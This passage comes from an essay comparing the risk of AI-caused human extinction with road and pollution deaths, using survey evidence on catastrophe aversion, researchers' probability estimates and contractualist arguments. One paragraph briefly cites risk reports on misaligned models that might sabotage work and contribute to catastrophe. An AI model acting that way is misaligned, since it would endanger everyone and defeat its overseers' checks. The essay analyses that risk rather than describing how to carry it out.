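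Sharing a fate can also spare people grief. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. He thought they should fly together. If each takes a different aircraft, one will die and three will mourn, whereas if they travel together, they have a 75 percent chance of all surviving and a 25 percent chance of all dying.

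Rheinberger and Treich contrast this with the American president and vice president, who fly separately. Suppose each flight has a 1 percent chance of crashing. Flying together gives a 1 percent chance of losing both leaders. Flying separately gives almost a 2 percent chance of losing one, but only a one-in-10,000 chance of losing both. The leaders fly separately because the country needs somebody left to govern, whereas the family flies together so that nobody is left bereaved.

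The fairness argument is right that a shared risk has an advantage over air pollution or fast roads, where some people die for benefits that others enjoy. But it considers only who dies, not who benefits. In Bovens's example, all three people get the milk if it is safe. If AI succeeded but mainly benefited a few people, everyone else would have risked their lives for those few, even though failure would have killed everyone.

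### Fair shares and large accidents

Making people's chances of death more equal can make a large accident more likely. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that equalizing risks always conflicts with avoiding large accidents if people's risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich restate his result and extend it to correlated risks. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected deaths but a wider spread of possible death tolls.

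Suppose that one worker is certain to die and another is safe. Exactly one person will die. If each worker instead faces an independent 50 percent risk, their chances are equal and one death is still expected, but there is now a 25 percent chance that both die. More generally, let p be the larger of two people's risks and q the smaller, and move an amount d from one to the other. The chance that both die changes from pq to

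(p − d)(q + d) = pq + d(p − q − d)

This is an increase as long as d is smaller than the gap between the two risks, which is always true if the transfer only narrows the gap.

When many people are at risk, the conflict between spreading risk fairly and avoiding a catastrophe is usually too small to matter. Suppose pollution will kill 800 known people in a city of eight million, and a new policy spreads the danger so that everyone faces an independent one-in-10,000 risk. The number of deaths becomes uncertain, but it will almost always be between about 715 and 885. Spreading independent risks fairly therefore doesn't create anything like a danger of extinction.

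Correlation can change the result much more. Bernard and colleagues start with two people whose independent risks are 50 and 25 percent, then give each of them a risk of 37.5 percent. What happens to the death toll depends on how the new risks are connected:

| Risks | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25%, independent | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 37.5% each, independent | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
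| 37.5% each, never both | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| 37.5% each, always together | 62.5% | 0 | 37.5% |

Bernard and colleagues prove that equalising two people's risks makes those risks more catastrophic unless the correlation between them falls. If it falls far enough, a policy can make the two people's chances more equal and a double death less likely. For example, two miners who take turns in a dangerous tunnel have equal risks but can't die there together. The same result holds for larger groups if transferring risk from one person to another doesn't change how their risks are connected with everyone else's. Otherwise, equalising the risks can make them more or less catastrophic.

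A technology can also make risks both more equal and more correlated. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that makes up for differences in skill between drivers but has a fault that could crash every car on the same day. Extinction from AI is the extreme case, because everyone has the same chance of dying and everyone dies together. That risk is already spread as evenly as possible, so the only ways to improve it are to reduce it or to make people's fates less closely connected.

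### What people would pay to prevent

Some safety regulators have assumed that the public wants extra protection against large accidents. In 1994 British Rail began to spend up to £2 million to prevent a death where many passengers faced a danger they could hardly control, compared with about £715,000 in other cases. It based the higher figure on expert judgement.

Surveys of passengers gave little support for giving extra weight to deaths that happen together. After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how the public values safety. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports a 1994 survey of 222 people who used both the Underground and cars. Only 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67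 percent disagreed. When choosing between safety schemes that would prevent equal numbers of deaths, 46 percent preferred to prevent small accidents, 23 percent preferred large ones and 31 percent had no preference.

Survey participants valued safety more highly on the Underground than on the roads. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, attribute this entirely to passengers' lack of control and similar concerns, not to the possibility of a large accident. Some participants also doubted that money could prevent large accidents, since each has a different and unpredictable cause. Their answers therefore reflect this doubt as well as how bad they thought the deaths would be.

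Even a recent disaster did little to change people's views on large accidents. In 1998, 20 percent of 130 people thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, 23 percent of 150 people in a follow-up survey thought so. In 2003 the rail industry stopped using a higher value for large accidents. In 2006 researchers surveyed national samples of 1,033 and 1,957 people. On average, people valued preventing a death in a large collision 1.18 times as highly as preventing a single death, and a death in a tunnel fire 1.11 times as highly. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, did not find a significant difference between the value of preventing deaths in large accidents and in small ones.

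Studies outside British transport mostly agree. Of the 19 sets of results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people preferring the more catastrophic option, three show them avoiding it and three are mixed. In one American experiment, more than 70 percent of several hundred students would rather reduce accidents that kill one person than those that kill 300. Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, asked Swedish officials and members of the public to choose between safety projects. The public preferred to prevent small accidents. About 40 percent of the officials preferred to prevent small accidents, about 40 percent preferred to prevent large ones, and the rest had no preference.

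One exception is a study of 22 senior French officials, who strongly wanted to avoid large accidents, perhaps because they were responsible for safety in their areas. Another is a study of nuclear power, in which people cared more about the number of deaths in an accident than about its probability. People find nuclear accidents unusually frightening, so they may have been reacting to the cause of the deaths as well as the number.

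Some of the evidence that people accept catastrophes is weaker than it looks. In one experiment, 53 people had to divide a scarce medicine among 100 islanders. Equal doses would give each islander an independent 10 percent risk of death. Giving larger doses to half of them would lower that half's risk to 5 percent but raise the other half's to 15 percent. All but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting the more catastrophic option, as Keeney's theorem implies. But the standard deviation of the death toll is nearly the same for both options, 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, so the participants almost certainly chose equal doses because they were fairer.

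The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of participants chose the certain result, but when the same options were worded in terms of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble.

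### From thirty deaths to eight billion

Most of these studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) considered accidents with between one and 100 deaths and found that neither ordinary people nor hazard experts gave extra weight to large accidents. In an experiment about road accidents with up to six deaths a year, he estimated that people weighed an accident roughly by the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. Six deaths in one accident would then count as about 4.5 separate deaths.

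If the same rule held for all eight billion people, extinction would count as only about 210 million separate deaths. If the power were 1.16 instead, six deaths together would count as eight, and extinction as about 300 billion. A modest difference in how people judge a road accident therefore changes the count for extinction by a factor of about 1,500. We can't tell from the experiment whether either rule would still apply at that scale.

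Sunstein's example involves up to 200 million deaths, and Rheinberger and Treich list it among the cases in which people accept the more catastrophic risk. But even that disaster would leave most of humanity alive. People also struggle to grasp very large numbers of deaths, so their answers may not reflect a considered belief that additional deaths matter less.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* includes a question about whether people would rather prevent a painless extinction or a catastrophe that kills half of humanity but is followed by a full recovery. Extinction kills twice as many people and also ends humanity's future, so the choice can't isolate the effect of everyone dying together.

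The reasons people give in surveys may not apply to AI either. Some of Rheinberger's participants thought officials should answer for many small accidents but regarded a rare large one as a random event. If companies caused human extinction after years of warnings, few people would call it random. The surveys show that a regulator who wants to count extinction as worse than the sum of its deaths can't simply appeal to a known public preference. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner chose his own premium for the horror of extinction, valuing each death in it at $28 million. That was three and a half times the roughly $8 million that the Environmental Protection Agency was using about a decade later.

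*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues, by analogy with insurance, for extra caution about a particle-collider experiment that might, with very small probability, have caused a global catastrophe. Rational people often insure against a large loss even if the insurance costs more than they would lose on average. On this argument, if we would forbid an experiment certain to kill a given number of people, we should be at least as unwilling to accept a risk of global catastrophe with the same expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be at least as bad as an experiment certain to kill 8,000 people.

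The analogy between losing money and losing lives is incomplete. Losing your last thousand pounds hurts more than losing your first because you have less left to live on, but the last person to die in a disaster doesn't lose more years of life merely because others have died. To justify giving extinction extra weight, we need to find some loss beyond the years of life each person loses.

### What extinction adds for people alive now

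Consider a family of four who face either an AI that is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity or one with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk is 10 percent in both cases, but the family's prospects are very different:

| What happens to the family | A random tenth of humanity dies | 10% chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| All four survive | 66% | 90% |
| Some die and others survive | 34% | 0 |
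| All four die | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

People whose main fear is losing one another should prefer the risk of everyone dying together, as Schelling's family does. If a random tenth of humanity dies, someone with twenty close friends and relatives has an 88 percent chance of losing at least one of them, while extinction would leave no survivors to grieve.

But people also care about things that depend on others outliving them. A dying parent may hope that somebody will raise the children, and a doctor may hope that colleagues will finish her research. If a tenth of humanity died, most of these hopes could still come true. Extinction would end all of them, along with every language, craft and institution that people alive today have tried to preserve. This loss comes on top of the deaths, though many people would consider it smaller than the loss of their own lives or their children's.

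Extinction would also leave nobody to come to the rescue. After even an enormous accident, people elsewhere can save lives by treating the injured and bringing food to those cut off from supplies. If two risks have equal expected deaths, those figures already account for the lives rescuers would save, so we shouldn't count them again. But rescue could make a disaster with survivors less deadly than expected, while extinction offers no such chance. It also rules out compensation and a second attempt.

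A catastrophe that killed two-thirds of humanity would leave about 2.7 billion survivors, many of them bereaved, hungry and without working hospitals. Their suffering is one reason to think such a disaster would be worse than the same number of scattered deaths, though they might eventually rebuild and live well again. Extinction would rule out recovery, which matters mainly to survivors, but it would also leave nobody to suffer afterward. For people alive now, the harm per death could therefore be greater in a disaster with survivors than in extinction, although extinction would cause more deaths. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which is a further reason to avoid it on some moral theories but not on others.

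## How large each person's risk is

Whether a death in an extinction is worse than a death in a scattered accident matters less if one risk is a hundred times as large as the other. We can compare the risks by expressing each as deaths per million people per year. This number is also the average person's chance, in millionths, of dying from that risk in a year.

### Whole practices and single decisions

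The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 150 per million people. Air pollution caused 7.9 million deaths in 2023, or about 980 per million people, and accounts for about one in eight deaths worldwide. Both risks are far higher than one in a million.

The tiny numbers appear only when we look at one source, one rule or one product. Most of these come from cases discussed earlier:

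| Source of risk | Deaths per million people per year |
|---|---|
| All air pollution, worldwide | 980 |
| All road traffic, worldwide | 150 |
| The imaginary power station, for people in its city | 6 |
| American data centres by 2030, for Americans | 4 |
| Repeal of the American national speed limit, for Americans | 4 |
| AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, for British recipients | 3, once |

The vaccine figure counts only fatal clots, which were a little under a fifth of the clots in the British regulator's records. Governments approve power stations and speed limits one at a time, each adding a few deaths per million, and no government ever approved the total of 980.

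For AI, too, we have to choose between measuring the risk from the whole industry and the risk from one decision within it. Suppose that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and that a hundred releases contribute equally to it. Each release then adds about 0.105 percent, or 1,050 expected deaths per million people. That is slightly more than air pollution causes worldwide in a year, and about 175 times what the power station adds in a year. So at this level of risk, AI looks far more dangerous than the everyday cases, whether we compare whole practices or single decisions.

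### Converting estimates for AI

Researchers usually give the chance of an AI catastrophe over a period of years, or with no period at all. If p is the chance of extinction over t years, and the danger is the same every year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

For a 10 percent chance over ten years, the annual risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or 0.0105, which is 10,500 deaths per million people per year. This is slightly more than a tenth of the ten-year risk because only people who survive the early years face the later ones. Like the expected deaths in earlier examples, the figure is an average, and no single year would bring 10,500 deaths per million.

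| Chance of extinction in ten years | Deaths per million per year | Compared with roads | Compared with air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,500 | 70 times | 11 times |
| 1% | 1,000 | 7 times | About equal |
| 0.15% | 150 | Equal | About a sixth |
| 0.1% | 100 | Two-thirds | A tenth |
| 0.004% | 4 | Under 3% | Under half a percent |

AI is therefore more dangerous to the average person than road traffic if the chance of extinction is above about 0.15 percent per decade, and more dangerous than air pollution if it is above about 1 percent. Below about 0.15 percent, anyone who thinks AI calls for more caution than cars needs a reason other than the size of the risk, such as who benefits or whether people can correct a mistake. The whole AI industry would be no more dangerous than a single power station or speed limit only if the chance were about one in 25,000 per decade or lower.

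These thresholds count every death equally. But air pollution mostly kills older people, who lose fewer years of life than the forty or so that the average person would lose to extinction. If each person killed by pollution loses twenty years, the extinction risk from AI that matches air pollution falls from 1 percent per decade to about half a percent. The threshold for roads would change much less, because crashes kill many young people.

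### What researchers estimate

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, has given one of the few estimates that fit this scale directly. He puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, thinks the chance is at least 10 percent, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent. The commentator Andrew Doyle says Hinton's estimate covers thirty years.

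Some estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a time frame. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from less than 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9 percent, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

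A survey gives a better idea of what less prominent researchers think. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the 1,321 who estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5 percent, but some much higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2 percent. For extinction within a hundred years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean of 14.4 percent.

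| Estimate | Period | Deaths per million per year |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, 70% without regulation or a slowdown | 3 years | 330,000 |
| Irving, about 50% | None given | 67,000 over ten years, 6,900 over a century |
| Hubinger, over 10% | 10 years | Over 10,500 |
| Hinton, 10–20% | 30 years | 3,500–7,400 |
| Survey mean, 14.4% | 100 years | 1,550 |
| Survey median, 5% | None given | 5,100 over ten years, 510 over a century |
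| LeCun, under 0.01% | None given | Under 10 over ten years, under 1 over a century |

The period an estimate covers matters almost as much as the percentage. If the median researcher meant 5 percent over a century, AI is about half as dangerous as air pollution in an average year, though more than three times as dangerous as traffic. The survey also dates from 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, but someone could favour that policy whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

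The danger probably also varies from year to year. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's risk report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or training, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had described a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe.

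A low risk today is compatible with Hubinger's estimate for the decade. If the chance of extinction were 0.1 percent in the first year and grew by half each year, it would come to about 11 percent over ten years. Words such as "low" are also hard to translate into numbers. A 0.1 percent chance of extinction this year, which most people would call very low, would mean eight million expected deaths and be as large a risk to each person as all the world's air pollution.

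### Counting deaths and judging chances

Police and hospitals count road deaths, although the worldwide total includes estimates for countries with poor records. Researchers have to model deaths from pollution, and their results can differ by a factor of two, as the estimates for fine particles did. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

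There is no death rate from past extinctions that could settle that disagreement. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People also mean different things by "doom". Some include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive, so converting their figures into deaths makes the risk look larger than they intended.

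Estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who choose to attend such an event. Researchers who join or leave a company because of its dangers are not a random sample either, nor are those whose careers depend on the technology.

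Treating an estimate as zero because it is a guess would be a mistake. If you think there is a one-in-ten chance that Hubinger is right about a 10 percent risk, and that otherwise AI is perfectly safe, your own estimate is 1 percent per decade, about as large as the risk from air pollution. To get below the risk from roads, you would have to be more than 98 percent sure that he and everyone who agrees with him are wrong. Some people are that sure, but they need an argument for it, because the fact that nobody can measure the risk doesn't justify such confidence.

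The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

### Aaronson's 2 percent

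Estimating a risk is different from deciding how much risk to accept, and Scott Aaronson's figure of 2 percent is easily mistaken for an estimate. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he defines his "Faust parameter" as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says it might be as high as 2 percent. Häggström treats the figure as a limit on the acceptable risk of extinction, but Aaronson tied it to that particular benefit. Most of the other people at risk would presumably want a more practical one.

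Some readers took the figure for his estimate of the danger. He then gave an estimate, and it was also about 2 percent, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, later explained, half in jest, how he had arrived at the estimate. He took the geometric mean of about 50 percent, which his friends who worry about AI might consider sane, and about 0.1 percent, for all his other friends:

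√(0.5 × 0.001) = 0.022

Aaronson put a much higher probability on a catastrophe in which AI is involved in some way, alongside causes such as war or disease. In a later post named after the book it discusses, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that since he had failed to see as far ahead as others, the least he could do was update his views.

Aaronson's limit of 2 percent is generous. Spread over a decade, it allows about 2,000 deaths per million people per year, twice as many as air pollution causes and 13 times as many as traffic. If humanity took the whole risk at once, the expected deaths would be 160 million, as many as road crashes would cause in 130 years at the present rate. Bostrom's calculation permits far larger risks, but only because he assumes an enormous gain in life expectancy. Hubinger's estimate of the danger is at least five times Aaronson's limit, so anyone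 who accepted both would have to conclude that AI companies should stop.

### Paying to reduce a risk and imposing one

Rethink Priorities concludes that a contractualist donor may still have to put malaria charities first, even if AI endangers each person this much. The argument starts from the claim that we should rescue Jones and extends it to chances of harm. In one example, Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance, and you can remove either her risk or all of theirs. Protecting the 200 would save two lives on average, compared with half a life for Amy. But her claim is fifty times as strong as any of theirs, so on the ex ante view you should probably protect her.

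The last step is to compare bednets to protecting Amy, and preventing extinction to protecting the 200. Rethink Priorities uses the common assumption that an effort to prevent extinction might reduce the risk by one in 10,000. If this means a ten-thousandth of the existing risk, the benefit to each person depends on how large that risk is. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction from an asteroid at one in a million. Removing a ten-thousandth of that gives each person a one-in-ten-billion chance of being saved, which is less than one life worldwide on average. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, removing a ten-thousandth of that risk gives each person a one-in-100,000 chance of being saved and saves 80,000 lives on average. If the effort instead lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9.99 percent, each person's chance of being saved is one in 10,000, and the average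 is 800,000 lives.

Even that benefit to each person may be too small for a contractualist. Suppose that one bednet in a thousand saves the life of the child who sleeps under it. Each child with a net has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved by it, ten times the benefit anyone gets from the most effective of these efforts against extinction. A donor who never adds different people's claims together should buy the nets, even if spending the same money on preventing extinction would save 800,000 lives on average.

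Curran describes a case where the result is even harder to believe. A volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either make the city safe or treat Donald, who will otherwise die of an illness. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but both the ex ante and the ex post views seem to imply that the government should treat Donald. Curran agrees that contractualists can't comfortably accept this. She suggests that they could justify a long programme of protection against many natural disasters, because it would almost certainly save somebody. She doubts that the same defence works for efforts to prevent far-off catastrophes, because each effort changes the odds so little that no realistic number of them would make success likely.

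She explains that protecting a city from a volcano has a small chance of saving lives mainly because eruptions are rare, since evacuation plans and strong buildings work, whereas trying to prevent a catastrophe in the distant future has a small chance because we have so little control over what happens, however likely the catastrophe may be. A donor who funds AI safety research often has similarly little control, but an AI company deciding whether to train a dangerous system has complete control over what it does itself.

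The figure of one in 10,000 is the most optimistic estimate of how much a donor might reduce each person's risk by paying to address a danger that others create. It is not a measure of how much risk a company may impose. If training a system adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, each person's chance of dying rises by one in 100, which is 100 times the donor's figure. The company also leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing, whereas a donor who buys bednets instead leaves the risk from AI unchanged. Rethink Priorities itself observes that causing many people small harms to help one person seems harder to justify than failing to prevent those harms.

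On the roads, we distinguish between imposing a risk and failing to reduce one. Someone who gives to a malaria charity instead of paying for a crash barrier has done nothing wrong, even if the barrier would have made each passing driver slightly safer. But if he drives drunk past a school, he can't excuse himself by saying that each child's risk rose by only one in 10,000, or that he has saved more children with bednets. An imposed risk can still be acceptable, as the power station's may be, but whoever imposes it owes the people who face it a justification that a donor does not owe to everyone he could have helped.

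Rethink Priorities concedes that its argument fails if the risk of extinction is high enough and a donor can reduce it enough, but doubts that most people believe both of these things about AI. The risk is certainly high by Hubinger's estimate, but a grant for safety research may reduce it very little, and the same money could buy bednets. A government that forbids a dangerous training run doesn't face that choice, because it spends little money that could have gone to bednets.
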